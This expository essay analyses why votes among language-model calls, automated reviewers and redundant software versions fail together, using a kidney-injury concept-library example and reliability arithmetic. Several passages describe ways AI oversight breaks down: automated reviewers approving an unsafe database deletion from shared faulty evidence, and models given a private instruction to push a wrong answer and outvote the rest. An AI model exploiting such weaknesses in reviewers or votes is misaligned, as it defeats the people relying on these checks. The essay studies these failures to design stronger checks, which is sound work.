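Models may also learn from the tests themselves. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options of medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the models' multiple-choice accuracy was 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. This does not prove memorisation, because easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct. A memorised answer key would not explain shared errors either, because a model that repeats the key is marked right even where the key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found one model that agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Such a model's real mistakes would go uncounted, so it would look more accurate than it is.

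A third possibility is that developers train models on other models' outputs and pass on the mistakes. There is little evidence for this. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but they knew of no published connection between the two. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, to reduce the effect of one model being built from another, and their trend persisted. However, some of those developers could still have trained on a competitor's outputs.

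Some apparent shared mistakes come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and they all give the same answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' errors on simple tests by hand. Faulty questions or keys caused more than three-quarters of the recorded errors on several tests, and none on others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question for which the key gives B and all four models answered D.

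Faulty keys could also make errors look more alike as models improve. If the key is wrong for 1% of questions, it causes few of the recorded errors when models make real mistakes on 30% of questions, but about half of them when models make real mistakes on only 1%. The models agree on every error that the key causes. Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of the Fermi questions as possible key errors, and removing those questions changed the average error that the models shared by only 5.3%. But their models were often wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, and faulty keys matter least when real mistakes are that common.

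## Reasoning steps that share the same background concepts

All the questions in those experiments were short enough for one call to answer. For larger questions, people use decomposed reasoning, which splits the question into many small reasoning calls and combines the answers. A reasoning call asks a language model, or a person with little time, to answer one small question from a short text. Decomposed reasoning adds a new way for calls to fail together, because many of them may work from the same written definitions, and a mistake in a definition can mislead every call that uses it.

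### Why each call sees so little

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. In an idealised form, a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies in turn. *Factored Cognition*, a guide from the non-profit research organisation Ought, uses the term for breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks".

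The calls deliberately see little text, because a supervisor can check a step that took a few minutes and rests on a page of text, but not an understanding that somebody built up privately over a month. A designer might therefore give each worker only fifteen minutes, a question and the answers to any subquestions.

This makes some questions difficult, because they depend on concepts that people learn slowly. Someone who solves a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook has usually done the exercises in the earlier chapters, and nobody can do those in fifteen minutes. So someone has to write the concepts down in advance in a concept library, a set of definitions, rules and summaries, and each worker reads only the entries needed for their step.

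For example, suppose a hospital wants to know whether patients on a new drug suffer acute kidney injury more often than other patients. A separate call reads each patient's record and answers yes or no, and further calls add up the answers and compare the groups. Every call that reads a record also gets the library's entry on acute kidney injury. A patient has the condition if the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within two days or reaches at least 1.5 times its usual value within a week. Suppose the entry was mistakenly written with "and" instead of "or". A patient whose level went from 1.0 to 1.4 in two days has the injury, but every call that applies the entry as written will answer no.

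Designers repeat each call because mistakes accumulate. If each call is wrong 5% of the time, a hundred calls in a row will all be right in only 0.6% of runs. Voting on each step can correct accidental mistakes, but not those caused by something in the text that reliably misleads every call, as the misplaced "and" does.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) splits tasks into small actions and takes a vote on each. It assumes that separate calls make independent errors because they use different random seeds. As with separately written programs, independence justifies multiplying average error rates, as the paper's formula does, only if every step is equally difficult. The design also assumes that wrong calls seldom give the same answer, and puts the chance of this at no more than one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the limit is 1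 and rules nothing out. When there are more possible answers, a wrong definition can still lead all the calls towards the same wrong one.

### Adding a library to the model

Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function θ(x) depends only on the input. We can extend it to decomposed reasoning by defining θ(x, C) as the chance that one call gets step x wrong when it works from library C. Both x and C are uncertain, since nobody knows which step will come next or which library the project's writers will produce.

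Once the step and the library are fixed, calls fail independently, so the earlier formula for two versions still holds, with the library as a second source of variation:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X, C)²] = p² + Var(θ(X, C)),

where p is the failure probability of a single call. To separate the two sources, let M(x) be the average of θ(x, C) over all the libraries that the writers might have produced, and V(x) its variance over those libraries. If the choice of library has no connection with which step comes next, then

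Var(θ(X, C)) = Var(M(X)) + E[V(X)].

Var(M(X)) is the part due to the step. It is large if some steps are hard whichever library the calls use. E[V(X)] is the part due to the library, and it is large if the same step is easy with one library and hard with another.

Now suppose each of the two calls has its own library, and separate writers produced the two libraries in the same way. On step x, each call is wrong with probability M(x), and the two are independent, so

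P(both fail) = E[M(X)²] = p² + Var(M(X)).

Separate libraries therefore remove the part of common-mode failure due to the library and leave the part due to the step. In Salako and Strigini's terms, a shared library is a common influence, and they show that replacing a common influence with separate draws never makes a pair less reliable on average.

### How much a vote can remove

Suppose the definition that a step needs is wrong with probability 0.01. When it is wrong, a call fails with probability 0.9. The remaining calls succeed, perhaps because the model remembers the correct definition from its training. When the definition is right, a call still fails with probability 0.05, for instance by misreading the record. These numbers are invented to make the effect easy to see.

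A single call fails with probability

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585.

A vote of three on a yes-or-no question fails with probability 0.972 if the definition is wrong and 0.00725 if it is right, so overall it fails with probability

0.01 × 0.972 + 0.99 × 0.00725 = 0.0169.

If the calls failed independently, the figure would be 0.0099. With nine calls, the vote fails with probability 0.0100, and further calls make almost no difference. By then, voting has removed nearly all the failures caused by misreadings, and almost all the rest come from a wrong definition.

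The user can't recognise these failures by looking for disagreement. When all three calls agree, they are wrong 0.87% of the time, about 36 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. When all nine calls agree, they are still wrong 0.6% of the time.

Changing how the votes are counted doesn't help either. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of the same form, in which nine workers have one error rate in ordinary cases and another when a shared failure occurs. It compares one supervisor who counts all nine votes with three team leaders who each pass on the majority vote of three workers. With the numbers above, the supervisor is wrong on 100 steps in 10,000 and the team leaders' majority is wrong on 101.

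A correlation figure would make this library look much safer than it is. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if any two votes have correlation ρ, the variance in the share of correct votes approaches p(1 − p)ρ as votes are added. Here ρ is about 0.13, so by the formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič used, no number of these calls is equivalent to more than about 7.7 independent ones. A vote of seven independent calls would be wrong on only about 4 steps in 10,000, but the error rate with this library approaches 100 in 10,000 as calls are added. The correlation is modest because the shared failure is rare, but when it happens, nearly every vote is wrong.

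A large enough vote would overcome a wrong definition if fewer than half of the calls followed it, just as a large enough group of agents' programs would have outvoted the circle mistake. A model with good knowledge of the subject may detect that an entry is wrong and ignore it. But designers use libraries because they don't expect the calls to have that knowledge, and they usually instruct the calls to follow the text.

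### Separately written libraries

How much separate libraries help depends on whether their writers make the same mistakes. In the table, each writer gets the definition wrong for 1% of steps on average, and a wrong definition has the same effect as before. The cases differ only in how the mistakes are spread among the writers. In the cases with separate libraries, every call has its own library.

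| Wrong votes per 10,000 steps | 1 call | 3 calls | 9 calls | Very many calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls share one library | 585 | 169 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate libraries, any definition is wrong in 1% of them | 585 | 99 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Separate libraries, a tenth of the definitions are wrong in 10% of them | 585 | 115 | 4 | 0 |
| Separate libraries, one definition in 60 is wrong in 60% of them | 585 | 170 | 108 | 167 |

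If the mistakes are slips that any writer might make anywhere, such as typing "and" for "or", the whole variance is due to the library. Separate libraries then make the calls independent. If the mistakes are concentrated on a few definitions that most writers misunderstand, about 60% of the variance is due to the step, and separate libraries gain almost nothing. With nine calls or more they do worse than a single library. A single library has a 40% chance of getting a treacherous definition right, but a large vote among libraries will get it wrong nearly every time. (The earlier result that separate draws never do harm was about both of two calls failing, which is a different question from whether a majority fails.)

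A project can't tell from a writer's error rate which of these cases it is in. It would have to compare several libraries against a trusted one, as Knight and Leveson compared their programs with a reference program.

### A chain of steps

Sharing a library can be an advantage between different steps of one argument, although it was a disadvantage for the repeated calls discussed so far, because those calls were supposed to correct each other.

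Suppose the final answer is right only if all of 100 steps are right, and each step has enough calls for the vote to fail only when the definition is wrong. If all 100 steps use the same definition, they go wrong together in 1% of runs and are all right in the other 99%. If each step uses a different definition, and each definition has its own 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one step goes wrong is

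1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

With ten definitions shared among the steps, it is about 10%. The average number of wrong steps is one per run in every case, but with a shared definition, the wrong steps are concentrated in a few runs that fail completely.

With correct definitions but only three calls per step, ordinary misreadings would still make the vote go wrong at one or more steps in 52% of runs. With nine calls per step, this falls to 0.3%.

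Separate definitions become safer when the final answer can survive a few wrong steps. In the kidney example, one wrong verdict in a hundred would hardly change the hospital's conclusion. If each verdict uses its own definition, more than ten would be wrong in fewer than one run in 100 million, whereas with a single shared definition all of them are wrong in one run in a hundred. Even then, a consistent mistake might do little damage, because the hospital is comparing two groups. A definition that is too strict undercounts injuries in both, and the drug might still show up as worse.

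A designer whose argument needs every step to be right would therefore want few definitions along the chain and different versions of each definition among the repeated calls. These aims are compatible. If three writers each produce a library and a majority of the libraries decides each step, a chain with 100 separate definitions goes wrong in about 3% of runs instead of 63%, and a chain with one definition goes wrong in about 0.03%. These figures depend on the writers' mistakes being independent, and mistakes in separately written programs often have not been.

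### Reviewers who read the same faulty evidence

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which automated reviewers vote on whether to allow a risky change to a computer system. In one example, the reviewers consider a request to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy, but three queries are running on it. If all the reviewers rely on the monitoring service, they share its error, just as reasoning calls can share a wrong definition.

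He and Yu count the fewest upstream faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve the change. If approval takes three of five reviewers, and one out-of-date measurement reaches three of them, the count is 1. They prove that adding reviewers cannot raise the count if the number of approvals required stays the same, because any group that could approve the change before still can. The count covers only the faults that someone has thought to list. Under a two-out-of-three rule, three copies of one model reading three separate sources have a count of 2, but listing a fault in the model itself reduces it to 1.

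He and Yu then simulated votes in which one source was faulty and the change was unsafe.

| Reviewers | Unsafe approvals, two of three needed | Unsafe approvals, all three needed | Reviewers disagreed, two of three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% | 25.8% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% | 26.1% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% | 90.8% |
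| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% | 91.7% |

The simulation's reviewers were random draws instead of language models, with a fixed chance of passing on the fault, which was 94% for a faulty measurement. Putting θ = 0.94 into the formula for a vote of three, 3θ² − 2θ³, gives 98.96%, the figure that He and Yu calculate for that kind of fault. The "different models" differed only in their labels, so the simulation could not have shown a benefit from using real ones. He and Yu present the results as a check that their program reproduces the arithmetic. They have also written 120 tasks for testing real models, but report no results from them.

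In the simulation, the reviewers disagreed in nine votes out of ten when they had separate evidence, which would alert an operator that something was wrong. When they shared the faulty evidence, they agreed in about three votes out of four.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) tested real models in a similar situation. Some models in each group received a private instruction to favour the same wrong answer, while the rest received only the question. If three models out of five follow such an instruction, the other two lose the vote. The paper proposes having the models take turns adding to a single response instead, so that a model without the instruction can object before the others have finished. In tests with models from five families on six sets of reasoning problems, this recovered much of the lost accuracy, even when most of the group had the instruction. But it works only if some models have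 not received the misleading text, and when all calls share a library, every call receives it.

### A million steps with one strategy

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest published test of voting on small steps. The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, separate calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini proposed the move and the resulting position, and the system passed the answer that won the vote to the calls for the next move. It made every move correctly.

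The voting rule was to keep calling the model until one answer had three more votes than any other. Suppose a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. If a call is wrong once in a thousand times and k is 3, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, and a run of a million steps about once in a thousand runs. The formula needs p to be above one half, and the calculation for the whole run assumes that p is the same at every step. Meyerson and colleagues regard this as reasonable for their puzzle because its steps are so uniform. They chose a lead of three after measuring the model's error rate on a sample of steps. By their formula, that lead gives a 95% chance of a perfect run if the model is wrong on no more than about one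 step in 270.

Their direct evidence for independence is weak. They ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. At the highest error rate that a lead of three allows, independence predicts only about 0.13 steps with errors in both runs. Even if shared errors were five times as common, the two runs would have had none about half the time.

The full run showed that errors were not independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps. The number of such steps was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues kept very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of the shared errors.

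Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. Both wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it mistake the bottom disk on the third peg for the top one, and so choose the same illegal move. They differ only in the resulting position they write down. Votes had to match on both the move and the position, so the votes for this mistake were split between two candidates. The right answer still got more votes when the researchers drew more samples, but its margin would have been smaller if the wrong answers had matched exactly.

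Every call also received the same two-rule strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. This was in effect a concept library with a single entry, which the researchers knew was right. They supplied it to test the model's ability to carry out a plan separately from its ability to find one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that voting removes mistakes in following correct instructions, but it couldn't show what happens when the instructions are wrong.

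The strategy works only for an even number of disks. If the puzzle had 19 disks, calls that followed the same text perfectly would make 524,287 legal moves, possibly without a single disagreement, and leave the stack on the middle peg. Voting on each step couldn't reveal the problem, because every move would be correct according to the text. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions from call to call to make errors less alike. That could help if a particular wording confuses the model, but it wouldn't correct a wrong rule.

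They also tried a system that has to find its own way to split up the problem. Calls to the same model voted on how to break a multiplication into simpler ones, and then on the answers. The first option to reach a set number of votes won. When that number was large enough, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This system doesn't depend on a strategy supplied in advance, but the model probably needed no library for multiplication.

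### Library writers and the programmers of 1986

N-version programming suggests that separate writers will often make the same mistakes in their libraries. Some of the 1986 programmers forgot the same 180-degree case without speaking to each other, and writers who trained on the same material may have the same gaps. The risk may be greater if language models write the libraries. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Free-text definitions leave more room for different mistakes than multiple-choice questions do, so libraries may overlap less. But a project that asked several models to write its legal definitions separately could not count on a majority of them being right.

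Separate writers may also copy from the same source. He and Yu mention several stored copies of data that all come from one corrupted database. Three medical libraries that follow the same outdated guideline are no better than one, even if their writers never met.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a written concept can be read. The programmers' misconceptions about geometry were unwritten, and researchers found them only by running a million test cases and tracing the failures back through the programs. A library definition is a sentence or two long, so a kidney specialist could probably spot the misplaced "and" in a minute, and correcting it would correct every step that uses the definition. Without a library, each call would rely on its own idea of acute kidney injury, and a reviewer would have to infer the mistake from the verdicts. A shared library therefore puts a large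 risk in one place, where a project can examine it carefully. A project with separate libraries for each call has several times as much text to check.

Reading is better for finding false statements than omissions, though. The programmers who overlooked the 180-degree case had left it out, and a library entry can have the same kind of gap. Even with "or" in the right place, the definition of acute kidney injury given earlier leaves out a third way to qualify, passing too little urine for six hours. A reader who did not already know about it would find nothing wrong with the entry.

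## Checks that a shared mistake cannot pass

Users tend to be reassured when calls agree, even if all the calls read the same library entry. The invented figures from the shared-library example show how much this agreement should reassure them.

### How much agreement proves

Suppose again that the definition behind a step is wrong with probability 0.01, that a call misled by it fails with probability 0.9, and that a call with a correct definition fails with probability 0.05. Five calls answer a yes-or-no question and all give the same answer. There are only two possible answers, so the five calls are either all right or all wrong. They are all wrong with probability

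0.01 × 0.9⁵ + 0.99 × 0.05⁵ = 0.0059049 + 0.0000003 = 0.0059052

and all right with probability

0.01 × 0.1⁵ + 0.99 × 0.95⁵ = 0.0000001 + 0.7660431 = 0.7660432.

The calls therefore agree on about 77% of steps. When they do, the chance that they are wrong is

0.0059052 / (0.0059052 + 0.7660432) = 0.0076,

or about 0.8%. A user who assumed independence would take the failure rate of a single call, 0.0585, and calculate

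0.0585⁵ / (0.0585⁵ + 0.9415⁵) = 0.0000009,

or about one in a million. The true figure is roughly 8,000 times higher.

Agreement is still useful, since a single call is wrong 5.85% of the time. But it mostly rules out misreadings of the record, which cause only about one in 19,000 of the unanimous wrong answers. It only slightly lowers the chance that the definition is wrong, from 1% before the calls answer to 0.76% after all five agree.

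Disagreement is a slightly better clue when counted over many steps. With these figures, the five calls disagree on 41% of the steps that use a wrong definition and on 23% of the others. The rate is higher for wrong definitions only because one misled call in ten gets the answer right anyway. If the calls followed the text 99% of the time, they would disagree on only 5% of the steps with a wrong definition, so the faulty entry would seem to be the clearest in the library.

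Back-to-back testing of programs has the same weakness, and Susan Brilliant and Knight calculated how many extra tests it can require. Suppose a fault makes one of two versions fail with probability p on a random test, and the other version gives the same wrong output on a fraction r of those failures. A tester who knew the right answers would find the fault after 1/p tests on average. A tester who only compares the versions needs up to 1/(1 − r) times as many, or twice as many if r is 0.5 and 50 times as many if r is 0.98. If the fault causes one failure in a million tests, a tester needs about 3 million tests with known answers to have a 95% chance of finding it, or up to 150 million comparisons at r = 0.98.

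That is the worst case, in which the other version's fault never shows on its own. The two 1986 versions that overlooked the 180-degree case failed 231 and 37 times in a million tests, so the first sometimes failed alone. Even if the second version's wrong outputs always matched the first's, comparison would expose the first fault after about 5,000 tests on average and the second after another 27,000. A tester with the right answers would still need about 27,000 tests to find the second fault, so the overlap would add only about a fifth to the testing.

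Calls that faithfully follow one wrong definition have an r of 1, so comparing their answers will never expose it.

Comparing versions takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway. In a reactor protection project mentioned in Knight's report, comparison found 18 errors, about 14% of all those detected, after every other check had finished. The risk is that a project will skip other tests because of it. The developers of the Airbus A310's slat and flap software skipped the separate testing of modules, arguing that the two versions "each provide for the other the most stringent test environments." Engineers at Sperry, who also compared two versions of a flight-control program, worried about faults common to both and made comparison only one part of their testing.

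### Checks that do not use the shared concept

A check can catch a shared mistake only if its standard of correctness comes from a different source. In a 1990 paper, Leveson, Stephen Cha, Knight and Timothy Shimeall compared voting with self-checks, which are tests a program runs on its own results as it works. Twenty-four programmers each wrote checks for an aerospace program, first from the specification alone and then after reading an existing version. The checks exposed faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed over a million random inputs.

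This is probably because a self-check can look at intermediate values, whereas a vote compares only final outputs. An intermediate value can be wrong without changing the output, as happened with the logical OR in Bishop's reactor programs. The study is therefore good evidence that self-checks find hidden mistakes, and weaker evidence that they find mistakes every version shares. It also found large differences between programmers. Some put a good check in the wrong place, and many checks raised false alarms. Checks written from the specification did worse alone than when combined with checks written after reading the code. Van der Meulen likewise found later that run-time checks helped less than a second version, and less consistently.

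In the kidney example, a hospital could check that every patient who needed dialysis for a sudden kidney injury got a "yes" verdict. This check doesn't use the library's entry, but it would miss the misplaced "and" because patients ill enough for dialysis nearly always meet both halves of the definition. The entry fails on milder cases, such as the patient whose creatinine went from 1.0 to 1.4. Comparing the verdicts with diagnoses in discharge letters would work better, although doctors also overlook mild injuries, so some mismatches would be their mistakes.

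A check's false alarms can outnumber its genuine ones. Suppose a check flags half of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, and the project applies it whenever five calls agree. Right answers are so much more common that only about one alarm in six is genuine. But a wrong definition produces a cluster of genuine alarms. Of twenty agreed answers that rest on it, about ten will trigger an alarm, compared with fewer than one if the definition were correct. A reviewer should therefore group the alarms by definition before investigating them individually. This fails if the check cannot detect the particular mistake, as is the case with the dialysis check.

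Littlewood and colleagues ask how likely any defensive code is to fail on the same occasions as the program it protects. This depends a good deal on who writes the code. Someone who has just read the faulty entry will probably write a check that contains the same "and".

### Retrying with a slightly altered input

Programs often fail only in special circumstances, so a program that fails on one input may succeed on a nearly identical one. Paul Ammann and Knight called the deliberate use of this effect "data diversity" and tried it on seven known faults in the launch programs from 1986. Since radar positions are imprecise, they could move every point a short distance in a random direction without changing what the input meant. The program runs once, and if its result fails a test, it runs again on the altered points.

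| Share of a fault's failures that remained | Points moved 0.001, one retry | Moved 0.01, one retry | Moved 0.1, one retry | Moved 0.1, three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four faults, in versions 6 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A fault in version 7 | 92% | 59% | 26% | 3% |
| A fault in version 9 | 99% | 90% | 39% | 7% |
| Another fault in version 6 | 100% | 98% | 87% | 75% |

The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, so all these movements were small. In their summary of the published experiment, Littlewood and colleagues say the chance of a retry failing ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

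The size of the failure region explains much of the difference. The persistent fault in version 6 had a far larger failure region than one of the faults that disappeared, and a small change to an input seldom moves it out of a large region.

Retries also fail together, for the reason that separately written versions do. Let Q be the chance that an altered input fails, given that the original did. Q is close to 1 for an input deep inside the region and lower for one near its edge. If the program fails with probability p, then after n retries it still fails with probability

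p × E[Qⁿ],

which is at least p × E[Q]ⁿ. For the stubborn fault, E[Q] was 0.87. Three independent retries would have left 66% of the failures, and the measured figure was 75%.

These figures assume that the test of the result is always correct. Without a reliable test, a project can run several copies of the program on differently altered inputs and take a vote, but it then has to handle copies that correctly disagree because their values fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

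Altered conditions can help a great deal with faults that depend on a passing state of the machine. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step. The second copy survived 82% of the software failures, because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state.

A wrong definition is more like the stubborn fault. Changing the patient's creatinine from 1.40 to 1.41, or rewording the record, may correct a call that misread one phrase, but every call will still apply the "and". Altered inputs can also detect errors when a tester knows how the output should change. Knight, Ammann and Santos (1991), in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, planted faults in commercial programs, looked for them this way and concluded that the method can be effective. In the hospital, converting the creatinine values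 to another unit should leave every verdict the same. A changed verdict would expose a call that mishandles units, but a call that applies the wrong definition correctly would give the same wrong verdict twice.

### Concepts from different sources

Besides requiring teams to use different languages or algorithms, engineers can ask each team to do a different job, an approach called functional diversity. For example, an aircraft may carry instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical principles. *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, by Voas, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the two types of flight-control computer in the Airbus A320, which different manufacturers built to different functional specifications. A mistake in one specification need not appear in the other. The paper also quotes a draft guide from Canada's nuclear regulator, which requires two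 separate shutdown systems in a reactor. The guide warns that the systems may be less diverse than they look if both use software to do much the same job, and it recommends different functions, sensors and timing.

For a concept library, this would mean deriving each concept in more than one way. One library could define acute kidney injury by creatinine and another by urine output. A third could give past cases with kidney specialists' rulings instead of a definition. A typing error in the first would not recur in the others, and the second would include the urine criterion that the first left out. That is an advantage over asking three writers to summarise the same guideline. The method does not protect against errors in other material that all the calls read. If the laboratory mislabelled a blood sample, every call that uses creatinine will be misled.

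### Counting the failures that remain

A project can measure its remaining common-mode failures if it has some steps with trusted answers, which must come from people who did not use the library. Suppose N calls answer a step and k of them are wrong. The share of pairs in which both calls are wrong is

k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

and the average of this over many steps estimates how often two calls fail together. With the invented figures, that is about 106 times in 10,000 steps, where independence predicts 34.

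The project can measure how much of the excess comes from the library by pairing calls that use separately written libraries. If writers make mistakes at random, such pairs fail together 34 times in 10,000. If the mistakes are concentrated on one definition in 60, which most writers get wrong, the pairs fail together about 77 times in 10,000. Nogueira and colleagues' redundancy effectiveness does not separate these two causes.

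The number of definitions matters as much as the number of steps. If 10,000 test steps all rest on ten definitions, and each definition has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 90% chance that all ten are right. The test would then show hardly any shared failure, and the project would learn little about the mistakes its writers may make next time. A test needs about 300 definitions to have a 95% chance of including a wrong one.

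### Planting errors

A tester can plant errors instead of waiting for programmers to make them. Voas and colleagues did this with three student-written versions of a controller for the traffic lights at a road junction. Their tool first ran each version normally on every input and stored the outputs. It then ran the versions again, corrupting a value at one statement after another, and recorded each case in which two or more versions produced the same wrong output.

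| Versions | Identical wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| A and B | 156 |
| B and C | 143 |
| A and C | 631 |
| All three | 101 |

Programs A and B had the most similar code and C looked very different from both, yet A and C shared by far the most failures. Many of these came from corrupted values in the routines that set up the program's starting state, which happened to be similar in A and C. Comparing two programs as a whole is therefore a poor way to judge how differently they will fail.

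The counts depend on which statements the tool corrupted and how, so they are not failure rates. Voas and colleagues give no assurance that the corruptions resemble real mistakes, and they had not checked the results by hand or worked out how many of these cases would have defeated the vote. The students had probably talked to one another.

Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, try to turn planted faults into a probability for two particular programs. For each program they work out φ(x), the chance that it fails on input x when it contains a fault drawn at random from a list. The two programs then fail together with probability

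E[φA(X) × φB(X)].

This looks like Littlewood and Miller's formula, but it averages over the faults that might be in two existing programs instead of over all the programs that teams might have written. A project can calculate it, since it has the two programs and can plant as many faults as it likes. The hard part is now deciding which faults to list as representative and how common each one is, and Chen and May accept that this usually takes subjective judgment. When they tried the method on the "3n+1" problem, they took the faults and their frequencies from van der Meulen and Revilla's study of the online judge and got nearly the same results as the study. That confirms the arithmetic, but a new project would have no such record to draw on.

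Their model also gives a reason to test versions on different inputs. Suppose the same tests have ruled out failures in two versions on half of all the inputs met in use, and any remaining failures are spread evenly and independently over the other half. The versions will fail together twice as often as they would if their failures were independent over all inputs, because both sets of failures are confined to the same half.

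Planting errors in a concept library is simpler, because the entries are short. A tester can change "or" to "and" in one entry, run a hundred calls on patients for whom the change matters, and count how many repeat the mistake. A vote can help only if fewer than half of them do. The tester can also see which checks detect the planted error. Voas and colleagues describe simulating errors in specifications to find the passages where a slight mistake would make the whole system fail. Testers could look for such entries in a concept library the same way, and reviewers could read those most carefully.

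Planted errors can also test the reviewers. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed putting known errors into a program and using them to calibrate the testing. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted mistakes in a library, along with 4 real ones, they have presumably found about 80% of the real mistakes, so about one is left. This estimate holds only if real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. Omissions such as the missing urine criterion are probably harder to find, so more than one real mistake is likely to remain.

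### How much testing can prove

Testing the finished system avoids these assumptions about faults. A system that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n trials in a row. For p = 0.001 and n = 4,603 this is 1%, so after about 4,600 trials without a failure a tester can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails and nobody changes the system, the tester needs about 6,600 trials in all to reach the same confidence. If someone changes the system, Littlewood and colleagues advise treating it as new and starting again, because a correction can introduce a worse fault.

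Testers reportedly completed a test of this type on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

Testing calls on questions with known answers can expose a shared mistake even if the calls do not fail independently. If a wrong definition affects 1% of the questions that users ask, 4,600 trials will almost certainly expose it, provided that the trials resemble real use and somebody knows the right answer to every one. If a 100-step argument must fail less than once in 1,000 times, each step may fail only about once in 100,000 times, and testing one kind of step to that level takes about 460,000 trials. Testing whole arguments would take only 4,600 trials, but people usually split a question into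 steps because nobody has a trusted answer to it.

No such test can demonstrate much higher reliability. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and a test with acceptable error rates would take 342 years.

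They also examine two ways to shorten the wait. One is to track how the failure rate falls as testers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. In data from an earlier NASA experiment with six programs, testers would have to remove between 7 and 42 bugs before a program was reliable enough. Finding the last of them would take 19 to 66 years, even if the program received one input per minute in use and testing ran a thousand times faster. The other way is to test the versions separately and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at this level of reliability takes as long as testing the whole system.

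A system may be that reliable even if no one can prove it beforehand. Littlewood and colleagues cite control and monitoring systems whose records suggest about four failures per 100 million hours in functions that could affect safety, but that estimate came from long use.

### Separate definitions and comparable answers

Of the defences described here, separate definitions reduce common-mode failure most directly, but they also make the answers harder to combine. If some calls judge kidney injury by creatinine and others by urine, the total number of "yes" verdicts mixes two different measures. The two definitions will also disagree about some patients even when both are applied correctly. Suppose they differ on 300 patients in 10,000, and a misplaced "and" changes another 40 verdicts. A reviewer then has to settle 340 disagreements, only 40 of which come from a mistake.

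Software has the same problem. Leveson and colleagues remarked in the 1990 study that if versions needed identical internal states for a vote to compare them, there would be no reason to write more than one. A project can make its libraries comparable by first agreeing on exactly what each concept must cover, but then they all share any mistake in that agreement. If it keeps the writers apart to avoid this, it loses the conversations in which they might have noticed the mistake. Boeing refused diverse software because it would lose such conversations.

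Another way is to carry out the whole analysis once with each library and compare only the conclusions. This keeps each analysis consistent, but it can lose most of the protection. If an argument uses 100 definitions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong definition reverses the final yes or no, one library gives the wrong conclusion 63% of the time. A vote among the conclusions from three libraries is wrong about 70% of the time, while voting at every step, as calculated earlier, is wrong only 3% of the time. With ten definitions, a single library is wrong about 10% of the time, a vote on the conclusions 2.6% and a vote at every step 0.3%. An argument that rests on few concepts can therefore still benefit considerably from three libraries when only the conclusions are compared.
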